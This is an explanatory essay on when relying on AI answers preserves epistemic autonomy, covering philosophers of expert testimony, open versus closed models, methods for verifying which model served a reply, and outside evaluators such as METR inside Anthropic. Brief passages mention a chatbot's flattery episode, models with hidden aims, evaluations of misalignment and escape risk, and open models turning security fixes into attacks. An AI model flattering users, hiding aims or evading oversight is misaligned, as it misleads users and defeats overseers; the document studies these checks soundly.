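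Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else and who must be able to answer questions about it. In her example, a competent colleague reviews a patient's scans while his oncologist, Matilda, has a day off. They can speak only briefly before the appointment, so the colleague tells Matilda the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, without the details, and she passes it on to the patient. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is correct, but she couldn't tell the patient what the scans showed if he asked, and Lackey thinks an expert shouldn't assert a diagnosis on that basis. A doctor who passes on an AI system's diagnosis without looking into it is in the same position.

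The adviser model is weaker when the adviser is a chatbot. Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens, and is open to their concerns. Chatbots are patient and clear whether or not they are right, so these qualities do little to help people decide which answers to believe.

### Should an AI's answer replace one's own reasons?

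*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends this dispute to AI. Lange argues that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, whether or not they have beliefs, because they are reliably better placed than their users to answer certain questions. "AI preemptionism" is the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. Lange rejects this view because of three older objections to preemption, which he thinks are stronger when applied to AI.

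One objection is that preemption encourages uncritical deference. An authority may not have taken into account everything the layperson knows, but users may assume that a system with an impressive record has. The woman might assume that the chatbot had allowed for her age and other medicines even though she never mentioned them. This danger is real, but a preemptionist can answer that the chatbot was never an authority on her case because it lacked that information. The objection is stronger as a prediction about how people will apply preemption than as a refutation of it.

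Lange also worries about entrenchment. People raised in a cult may conscientiously judge that its leaders know best, and preemption would then make their beliefs rational. He thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what users see without their noticing, and because its errors lack the usual signs, such as hesitation or visible bad reasoning. Chatbots can now give some of these signs by expressing doubt and printing their reasoning, although the printed reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. The larger problem is that weighing all one's evidence doesn't help if everything one reads about a subject comes through one system, because that evidence has the same bias as the system's verdict.

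His remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own reasons and gives them nothing in return. A doctor who accepts an unexplained label on a scan has dropped her own reading and can't say what replaced it. This slightly overstates what preemption does, since on Zagzebski's view the doctor still has her old reasons and only stops using them for this question. The objection also fits an image classifier better than a chatbot that supplies arguments and links. But reasons that a doctor never uses may be hard to recover, and the evidence on lost skill somewhat supports that fear.

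Lange proposes replacing preemption with a total evidence view, which treats the AI's output as one reason among others. From this view he derives a rule that users should defer to the system by default. They should withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have reasons of their own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

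In an ordinary case, then, Lange's user does what a preemptionist would do. But recognizing the exceptions takes different kinds of knowledge. The woman can notice that her pharmacist disagrees, or that her headache began after a fall she didn't mention, but she can't easily find out whether anyone has tested the chatbot on questions about blood thinners or whether it often gets them wrong. Somebody would have to tell her, so the rule can't work through users' vigilance alone.

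Lange also claims that his view protects human skill, because people have to stay alert for exceptions. He gives no evidence for this, and a doctor who defers in nearly every case gets little practice at disagreeing. Lange admits that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, and names medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical testing as the closest. His advice therefore implies that people should not yet defer to most chatbot answers.

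### The testimony gap

Lange leaves open whether an AI system can tell anyone anything. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and to accept blame if the claim was careless. Most philosophers who have considered the matter agree that machines can't be responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines don't make assertions, and that an output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

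Brandom's own example suggests that this last step is too strong. He imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things. The parrot isn't claiming anything, but a listener can still infer that something red is nearby, as one might from an instrument such as a thermometer. Zagzebski is willing to treat a satellite navigation system as an authority. Sparrow and Flenady reply that somebody must have watched the parrot or tested the instrument and concluded that it was reliable, and that this person is responsible for the conclusion. They seem right about responsibility, but their reply doesn't show that a well-tested chatbot's answer is worthless to someone who knows the test results.

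The argument is more useful for asking who vouches for an answer. Sparrow and Flenady hold that a person who vouches for a machine usually needs some way to tell whether it is working properly, and needs standing among people who can judge that, such as membership of a profession or a record of sound judgement. The person needn't be able to explain how the machine works. A community can also decide later that it was wrong to accept someone's word for a machine, so Sparrow and Flenady think people can only patch the gap, never close it.

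They also warn against treating someone as vouching for a claim when that person never agreed to do so or had no way to check it. Terms of use that make the customer solely responsible for accuracy come close to this. The developer declines to vouch for the answer, so the woman has to vouch for it to herself, even though she asked because she didn't know it. The Munich court instead placed responsibility on the developer when it treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements.

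### How can a novice choose?

All these accounts require the layperson to recognise who deserves trust. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how, when two supposed experts disagree, a novice could do this without first becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence, and AI affects each differently.

A novice who can't judge the premises of the experts' arguments may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide because a good debater can produce them without knowing more. The warning is more urgent with chatbots, which can do the same.

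She can count how many other experts agree, but only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose expert X makes a claim and Y agrees. By Bayes' rule, the novice should multiply her odds that the claim is true by

When X makes a claim and Y agrees, the likelihood ratio for their combined testimony is [P(X says it | true) / P(X says it | false)] × [P(Y agrees | X says it, true) / P(Y agrees | X says it, false)].

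If X is right 95% of the time, the first bracket is 19, which takes her from even odds to 95%. If Y is equally good and independent, the second bracket is also 19, and she reaches 99.7%. But if Y repeats whatever X says, the second bracket is 1 and she stays at 95%. She also stays at 95% if Y repeats X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is as likely to repeat X when X is wrong as when X is right. Two chatbots that run on the same model can be like a guru and a follower. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. For instance, followers may have chosen their guru because he had often been right, and then the size of his following gives a newcomer some evidence that he is reliable.

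Credentials and the opinions of other experts are a third kind of evidence. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a report from an outside evaluator, and the novice must then decide whether to trust the evaluator.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives a novice a reason to prefer a test that the developer didn't pay for. It doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since companies may choose to fund studies of promising drugs.

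Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A novice can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair worked. Such checks help people who use AI to fix a program or find a street, but they help the woman on warfarin much less. Most people who take one ibuprofen with warfarin won't have a serious bleed, so she could follow bad advice several times and think it was good.

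Goldman's conclusion is mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that such evidence reliably gives novices a better justified judgement. If that pessimism is right, telling users to decide for themselves whom to trust protects their autonomy little more than telling them to check the answer.

### When is a judgement one's own?

Churina's team adopts Catherine Elgin's view that a person doesn't make a judgement of her own just by receiving a correct verdict. Elgin doesn't demand self-reliance, though. In *Epistemic Ecology*, she treats people as agents rather than onlookers, who together build their practices for finding things out and correct them when they fail. In her model, individuals rely on shared resources, such as common standards for correcting mistakes, and add to those resources in return. Autonomy and interdependence therefore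 strengthen each other, as New Books Network's introduction to the book puts it.

In other work, Elgin holds that people reason responsibly when they use only what they could defend among equals. A woman who can say "the leaflet warns against NSAIDs, and ibuprofen is one" passes that test, although she depends on the leaflet's writers for both facts. She probably wouldn't pass if she could say only "the chatbot told me".

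Suppose the chatbot now gives the right answer and tells her to avoid ibuprofen. In the first arrangement, she checks the leaflet herself. In the second, she doesn't check, because the developer has tested the model on pairs of medicines. In the third, a pharmacist who could lose his licence over a mistake compares the answer with her record and confirms it. She avoids ibuprofen each time, so any difference lies in her grounds for believing the answer. The table applies these philosophers' views to this example, which none of them discusses.

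| | She checks the leaflet | The developer has checked | The pharmacist checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwig | Rational, since the leaflet is itself the word of experts | Rational only if she has good reason to trust the company's testing | Rational unless she suspects bias or bad faith |
| Zagzebski | Second best if she judges the pharmacist more reliable than herself | She may let the answer replace her reasons if she conscientiously judges it more reliable than herself | She should let his view replace her reasons |
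| Lackey | She weighs the leaflet with what else she knows | One piece of evidence, perhaps with nobody to question about it | Strong evidence from someone who can answer questions |
| Lange | The leaflet could reveal a reason not to defer | She defers if the system has proved itself on drug interactions and no exception applies | He could reveal a reason not to defer |
| Sparrow and Flenady | She vouches for the answer, qualified or not | Nobody vouches unless the company does | He vouches |
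| Elgin | Her own judgement if she understands the warning | A verdict handed to her | Her own judgement if he explains and she follows |

The pharmacist does well in most rows because he knows the patient, can explain his reasoning and answers for his mistakes. He would do even better if her headache had followed a fall, because he might ask about that, which a leaflet can't do, and the developer's tests wouldn't include her.

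If the developer published its error rate on drug interactions, let outsiders confirm it and accepted liability for mistakes, Hardwig, Zagzebski, Lange, and Sparrow and Flenady would have much less to object to. Elgin and Lackey would also want reasons that the woman could follow and question. Whether her reliance is autonomous therefore depends on whether she has grounds for relying on the developer and could stop if those grounds failed, which accuracy alone doesn't settle.

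### Two arguments about who should do the work

People who want users to check AI outputs can argue that making them do so protects their epistemic autonomy. Their premises are that epistemic autonomy means judging reasons for oneself, that users do this when they check an answer but not when they accept it unchecked, and that users are able to check.

Autonomy also includes deciding whom to trust, which the opening premise leaves out. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* rejects the idea that autonomy means intellectual independence as a holdover from an overly individualistic picture of knowledge.

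Some checks also involve little judgement. A user who matches a sentence in a chatbot's answer with one on a website has mostly moved her trust from the chatbot to the website. That is an improvement if the website is more reliable, but she may not have weighed any reasons.

The claim that users are able to check is the weakest. The junior clinicians who read GPT-4o's medical text caught fewer than one in six hallucinations, and patients are unlikely to do better. Even if users could check, the argument would support giving them the means to do so, not requiring it, because a person who must spend her evening on a question she would rather leave to a pharmacist isn't obviously governing her own beliefs.

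The opposing argument is that most people can't check most answers, and trying takes time away from questions they care about. On this view, developers can check reliably, so letting them do it leaves people freer to think about those questions.

Someone who asked ten questions a day and spent ten minutes checking each answer would spend about 600 hours a year on checking. Hardwig says that he chooses where to establish his intellectual autonomy, and a person might sensibly choose to think for herself about her children's schooling or a local election rather than drug interactions. But the choice has to be hers, and she hasn't made it if a chatbot's design makes unchecked acceptance the default for everything, including the election. It is also unclear whether people spend the time they save on anything they consider important.

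The argument also requires that users have good grounds to believe the developer checks reliably, a premise its supporters may leave unstated. Without such grounds, the woman is lucky if the answer is right. Reliable checking also covers only questions that have a checkable answer. A developer that settles the minimum wage debate for its users is doing the thinking they were supposed to be free to do.

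With these corrections, the two arguments are much less opposed. Under both, she can leave drug interactions to someone else if she knows enough about that person or company, and she has a reason to judge contested questions herself. They still differ over settled questions that she could check but doesn't want to. Elgin's account suggests that she gives something up by accepting someone else's verdict, while Zagzebski's allows that she may lose nothing.

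### What a society can notice

The arguments so far concern one person's beliefs. Marchal and colleagues draw on a distinction between narrow epistemic agency, the ability to question and revise one's own beliefs, and a broader kind that includes contributing to shared knowledge and changing how a community weighs evidence. Relying on others can be reasonable for each person and still make a community worse at noticing its mistakes.

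Hardwig's best example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every number. He suggests that in such cases the community may know something that no individual in it knows. This is possible because its members hold the evidence between them, and each can challenge the parts they understand. A million people who accept the same chatbot's answer aren't a community of that kind, since they may hold no evidence between them.

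Some philosophers therefore argue that the reason to think for oneself is largely altruistic, because it makes the group more reliable even when it doesn't help the thinker. A rough calculation shows how this could apply to AI outputs. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a user who checks its answers catches 16% of the errors. Checking then saves her from a mistake in fewer than one in a hundred answers, so she has little reason to do it. Now suppose 10,000 people receive the same wrong answer, 1% of them check it, and 10% of those who spot the error report it. If they act independently, there is about an 80% chance that somebody reports it. If only 0.1% check, the chance falls to about 15%, though no individual would notice much difference.

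More checking by the developer would reduce errors, but it can't fully replace outside checkers. If the developer's reference is wrong, its tests will confirm the wrong answer, and only someone with another source of evidence can notice. Outside checkers also need different sources from one another, because a thousand users who all consult the same outdated leaflet will miss the same mistake.

The outsiders who check an answer don't have to be the people who asked the question. If five pharmacists each had an even chance of spotting a mistake in the answer, and always reported it when they did, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them reported it. This assumes they hadn't all learned the same mistake.

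## Do open models let users check more than closed ones?

Pharmacists can spot a mistake in a chatbot's answer using only the answer and their own knowledge, but other outside checks require access to the model itself. Developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters, or weights, which are one of several things a developer can make public. Anyone can download and run these weights, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host.

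| What is open | What outsiders can check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How often a fixed version goes wrong, and what happens inside it when it does | Anyone with a good graphics card for small models; companies and well-funded laboratories for the largest |
| Training data | Whether it contained the current guideline, or the questions of a test the model later passed | Teams with engineers and a lot of storage |
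| Code | How the developer trained the model, and which filters and hidden instructions surround it | Programmers can read it, but few can afford to repeat the training |
| Test results for each question | Whether the questions were fair and the score is right | Statisticians and specialists in the subject |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the printed argument holds up, though the model may have reached its answer another way | Anyone who knows the subject |
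| Logs | What someone asked and what the system replied | The deployer, or a court that orders their release |

Open-weight developers often publish the weights and little else. Logs are of limited help with a disputed answer. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post from August 2026, points out that Amazon's Bedrock service records customers' requests only if they switch logging on. Even then, a log shows that a request took place but not which weights served it.

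The largest open models are too big for most people to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, the parameters fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters and fits on one professional graphics card.

### What people can do with the weights

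A tester who keeps a copy of the weights can return to exactly the same model years later. Two hospitals can also confirm that they have the same version by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if even one parameter does. If Ceylan's team had used a downloaded model, they would have known that it didn't change during their two weeks of testing.

The same weights don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits calculates 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it adds from the left, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000, but as 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that a language model's results therefore vary with the software and with how many requests the machine handles together, and that one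 changed word can alter everything after it. A slightly different answer on a rerun is thus weak evidence that somebody swapped the model.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also ask it the same question in many different ways without paying its developer or hitting a usage limit. They can look at its internal activity, as Gorbett and colleagues did when they measured how often models share errors. They don't need permission, and the developer can't stop them from publishing an embarrassing result.

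Open weights don't show an ordinary user whether a particular answer is true. If the woman on warfarin downloaded the model that told her ibuprofen was fine, she could get the same wrong answer again, and she wouldn't be able to interpret the model's internal activity. She benefits from open weights mainly through other people, who may have tested the model on questions about blood thinners and published what they found. To use their results, she has to know which version of the model her chatbot runs.

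### What a closed service can change

The developer of a closed model can monitor it, correct it for every user at once and withdraw a bad version, and people the model harms know whom to sue. But the developer can also change the model without telling anyone. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that GPT-4o kept its name throughout the flattery episode of April 2025. Users couldn't tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

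Developers also offer dated versions of their models, which customers take to be fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this using a code that OpenAI attached to its replies to identify the setup behind them. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names, 11,600 times each, from one account and with the same settings. Even the replies from the steadiest model name, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, carried 37 different codes, and those from GPT-4.1 carried 223. No single code accounted for more than 19% of any model's replies.

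These results show that a customer can't use the code to confirm that the model is the one somebody tested last month. They don't show that OpenAI changed the weights, since a new code might mean only a different machine or a software update, and the company has never fully explained what the code covers. OpenAI has since deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a closed service could save money without its customers noticing. It could send some requests to a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, drop the early part of a long conversation, let the model reason for less time, or return a stored answer to a similar question. The list doesn't show how often companies do these things. Customers would have trouble finding out, since the service can also hide the model's reasoning and standing instructions, and its terms can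 restrict testing. A few outside evaluators now get privileged access, but most researchers have the same access as other customers.

### Testing a service from outside

Someone who has only the returned text can still detect some model substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of hosts that rent out open models. The test starts by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Suppose the claimed model would pick a less likely word 10% of the time at each of 100 points in a reply. A genuine reply would contain about 10 such words, with a standard deviation of 3. A reply with 20 would be 3.3 standard deviations above the average, so another model may have written it.

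An honest host can also produce unusual replies, because hosts choose their own temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A higher temperature makes the whole batch more surprising, while a host that occasionally swaps in a cheaper model makes only some replies stand out. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the batch, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations from the mean. It flags the host if it finds more of these than honest setups normally produce.

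With 200 requests, the test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. When a host sent a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. In one of the other three settings, the host substituted an earlier release of the same model. The test never detected this when the earlier release gave a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it gave a quarter.

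A flagged host may be honest. Suppose 5 of 100 hosts replace a tenth of their answers. If the test catches 69% of these hosts and wrongly flags 6.9% of the others, it flags three or four dishonest hosts and six or seven honest ones. The tester should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

The test requires the weights of the claimed model, so it can check whether a host really serves Gemma, but not whether OpenAI serves the model it advertises. Open weights help even people who never run the model, because testers can use the weights to check the service.

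Outsiders can compare a closed model's service only with its own past. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return for each word. These reveal changes as small as a single step of extra training, but only 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers users who don't get these probabilities and must keep false alarms, missed changes and the cost of requests low at the same time. Such tests can show that something changed but not whether the answers got worse, so a detected change is a good reason to check the answers again. A developer that recognised the test questions could also tune a new version to answer them as the old one did, so Ristea and Mavroudis advise testers to make their requests look like ordinary use.

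### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof gives a stronger guarantee. The service publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that those weights produced the text from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Checking a computation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a service claims that table *A* times table *B* gives table *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and compares *C* × *r* with *A* × (*B* × *r*). If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual method of computing *C* takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. Solberg's system uses a more elaborate method that also covers the steps between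 the table multiplications.

On one graphics processor, Solberg's system produced a proof for a run of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds and at a cost of 6.4 cents. Producing proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the models, and checking them took 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a much longer estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, based on an earlier system that needed 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Per parameter and token, Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster than the earlier system, which is a large gain but much smaller than the 18-day estimate suggests.

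The proof covers a version of the Qwen model that Solberg converted to use only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences, rather than the original. The two versions agree on the top choice for the next token 86.3% of the time, so a hospital would have to test the converted version separately. The proofs also leak a little information about the weights. This doesn't matter for an open model, but about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

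Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg describes its limits. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only one of them. It doesn't check how words are randomly selected from the likely options, and if a service cuts a reply short, the result still passes as if it were meant to be that length.

Song proposes that closed services record their normal computations and later prove a random sample of them. By default, the service proves 105 samples from each of three pools. If at least half of the work in a pool is bad, the chance that all 105 samples miss it is at most 0.5¹⁰⁵. A cheating service could keep redrawing the sample, but even after 2⁶⁴ attempts its chance of passing would be below one in two trillion for that pool. A service that cheats on slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the total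 number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. The method is also far from ready for large models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, at a weaker level of security.

Hardware attestation is cheaper and already on sale. A special chip measures the software a machine loads, then signs a statement about it. Phala's *Google* (2026), a sales page, offers Gemma 4 31B with signed receipts for 15 cents per million input tokens and 46 cents per million output tokens. An output of 4,096 tokens costs about a fifth of a cent at those prices, compared with 6.4 cents for Solberg's proof alone. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker, and noze notes that Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

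Whatever the method, such a proof shows where an answer came from, not whether it is correct. A service could attach a valid proof to the wrong advice that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

### The open-box fallacy

Looking inside a model may be a poor basis for deciding where people should use it if doing so doesn't show whether its answers are right. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They accept that studying a model's internals can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss, but they think it is a fallacy to make understanding those internals the deciding condition for using a system.

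They point out that societies have never required an understanding of how people's brains work before trusting them. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because she passed exams, works within a defined role, answers for her mistakes and can lose her licence. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than it showed up in the model's behaviour. In the same way, a model could hold information about bleeding risks and still tell the patient to take the pill.

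Their other main argument is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, AI made consultants faster and better at many tasks, but on one complex problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. Permission should therefore apply to a particular use of a model.

Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called Verification Coverage, which records whether six things are in place for each use. For the pharmacy chain's chatbot, they could look like this:

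- Domain coverage: the chain has approved the chatbot for questions about common medicines, and most real questions fall within that range.
- Verifier strength: someone can check the answers, for example against a drug database.
- Monitoring: the chain keeps testing after launch and would notice if the answers got worse.
- Accountability: a named person or company is responsible.
- Contestability: a customer can ask for reasons and have a pharmacist review the answer.
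- Revocation: the chain has decided in advance what error rate would make it switch the chatbot off, and who gives the order.

Each item scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 otherwise, and Verification Coverage is the lowest of these scores. A chatbot with everything except monitoring would average 0.83, but its Verification Coverage is 0, so the chain should not use it.

This rule would be hard to meet. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had documents describing a forward-looking study of their performance after release. If monitoring requires such a study, about 91% of the devices would fail, although some makers may monitor their products without saying so in those documents. Konrad and colleagues want institutions to publish all six scores because a single figure wouldn't show which item is missing.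 But each score is only 0 or 1, so a careful monthly test and a barely adequate one would get the same score.

It is also unclear how many people commit the fallacy. None of the rules that Konrad and colleagues survey, including the EU's AI Act, requires anyone to understand a model's internals before using it. They acknowledge that inspection may be the most direct way to detect a model with hidden aims. Their argument works better against the claim that open models are trustworthy because anyone can look inside them. Open weights help mainly with two of the six items, because they make independent testing easier and a fixed version is simpler to monitor. The other four depend on whoever puts the model to use.

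### Who corrects an open model, and who pays?

The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. If the original model gave a wrong answer about ibuprofen, a clinic that installed it last year and never updated it will keep getting that answer. The developer may not know the clinic exists and can't collect error reports from conversations it never sees.

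Patients harmed by an open model's error may also find it harder to get compensation. The developer may be in another country, may have charged nothing, and has no contract with the patient. If the clinic adjusted the weights, it and the developer can blame each other for the error. Konrad and colleagues reply that open release shifts the duty to check to whoever builds the model into medical care, who becomes responsible for that use. This helps a clinic's patient, who can find and sue the clinic. It doesn't help someone who runs the model on her own computer, since she is then her own deployer.

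Open release also makes misuse easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to other companies' models, so closed models contribute too. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

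Attacks using open models can be cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the open release of models with dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall the copies. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used one during an attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These dangers are a strong argument against releasing some models, but a much weaker one against releasing a model that is useful for questions about medicines and too weak to help an attacker.

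### How far behind are open models?

A model that is easy to check may still be worse at answering. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking skills was larger, at six to seven months in October. AISI put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

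How far open models trail closed ones depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One explanation is that open models' training data contained more of the public questions than closed models' did. Outsiders could check this if developers published the data. The public and private tests may also differ in difficulty or subject, which would produce different gaps even if no questions had leaked.

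### A hospital chooses

Suppose a hospital wants AI to answer its doctors' questions about drug interactions. It can buy a closed service or run an open model on its own machines. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) explain that running a small model locally keeps the data private, but using a more capable one usually means sending patients' data to someone else's server. They propose a protocol that would let an outside server run a large open model without seeing the questions, and let the hospital verify the result.

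The doctors ask 2,000 questions a week. If the closed service gets 3% of them wrong and the open model 5%, the closed service gives 60 wrong answers a week and the open model 100. But suppose an unannounced update raises the closed service's error rate to 8% until the hospital notices and has the old version restored. Each week of delay then adds 100 wrong answers.

| Wrong answers in a year | Closed service | Open model |
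|---|---|---|
| No bad updates | 3,120 | 5,200 |
| One bad update, noticed after a week | 3,220 | 5,200 |
| Two bad updates, each noticed after 13 weeks | 5,720 | 5,200 |

The closed service is much better if the hospital notices bad updates quickly, and slightly worse if two go unnoticed for three months each. The hospital therefore needs to test the service regularly, for example by asking it 200 questions with known answers each week, drawn at random from a large bank. At an error rate of 3%, the hospital would expect six wrong answers. If it investigated whenever there were 12 or more, it would have about one false alarm a year and would catch the bad update in the first weekly test nearly nine times out of ten.

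The open model doesn't need a weekly test to detect changes in its weights, because it changes only when the hospital changes it. It also keeps making the same kinds of errors, so the pharmacists can learn what they are. If a quarter of the errors involve the same few drugs, the hospital can send questions about those drugs to a pharmacist and cut the model's error rate from 5% to about 3.75%. It can do the same with the closed service, but an update may change which drugs the service gets wrong.

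The computing costs little compared with a pharmacist's time. If each question takes 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the weekly cost at Phala's prices for Gemma is 76 cents. A proof for every answer would add at most about $130 at Solberg's price. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each of 200 real answers would need nearly 17 hours.

The hospital remains responsible whether it chooses an open or a closed model. OpenAI's business terms leave the customer to evaluate the outputs, and with an open model there may be nobody to share the cost of a mistake. A hospital that buys a closed service can at least try to negotiate better terms, such as notice of every change, access to the old version for a few months and shared liability.

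This hospital should choose the closed model if it can legally send patients' data to the service and has staff to run the weekly test. Otherwise, the open model is the safer choice, despite its higher error rate. But the hospital first has to measure both error rates on its own questions. On 500 questions, the closed model would be expected to make 15 errors and the open model 25, a difference that could easily be chance. On 2,000 questions, the expected counts would be 60 and 100, and that difference is very unlikely to be chance.

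## Which institutions could spread the capacity to check?

The hospital in the last example could test its chatbot every week. A patient with one question can't, so she needs an institution that checks for her or makes her own checking easier. Such a body can fail her in several ways. It may go easy on the company that pays it, or it may be honest but publish its warning after she has taken the pill. Five tests catch most of these failures, and they apply to a regulator as well as to a conference or a library:

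- Independence: the body can report bad news without losing its income or its access.
- Access: it can see the outputs, models and records it needs.
- Money and skill: it has enough qualified people and can go on paying them.
- Freedom to publish: it can tell the public what it found and show the evidence.
- Timing: its findings reach users before they act on an answer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

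Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures can happen while a company is still using the model internally and much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with the same access as an employee.

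Anthropic started such an arrangement in October 2026 with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. They have company equipment, desks and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the redactions are for information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

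METR published two long documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement suggests that METR has at least some independence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk from the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to say so, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

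A British parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not supply the missing information, and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The public therefore knows METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but has to trust METR for much of it.

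Formal rights are a poor guide to how much evaluators publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to leave out. An evaluator with better access can often publish only a smaller share of what it knows.

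Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on evaluators' private judgement. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence were public, other researchers could dispute its interpretation and gradually develop standards. METR's experience supports her, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Her objection has less force for ordinary accuracy, which is easier to measure. An evaluator inside OpenAI could tell the public how many questions the company's hallucination test contains without revealing any.

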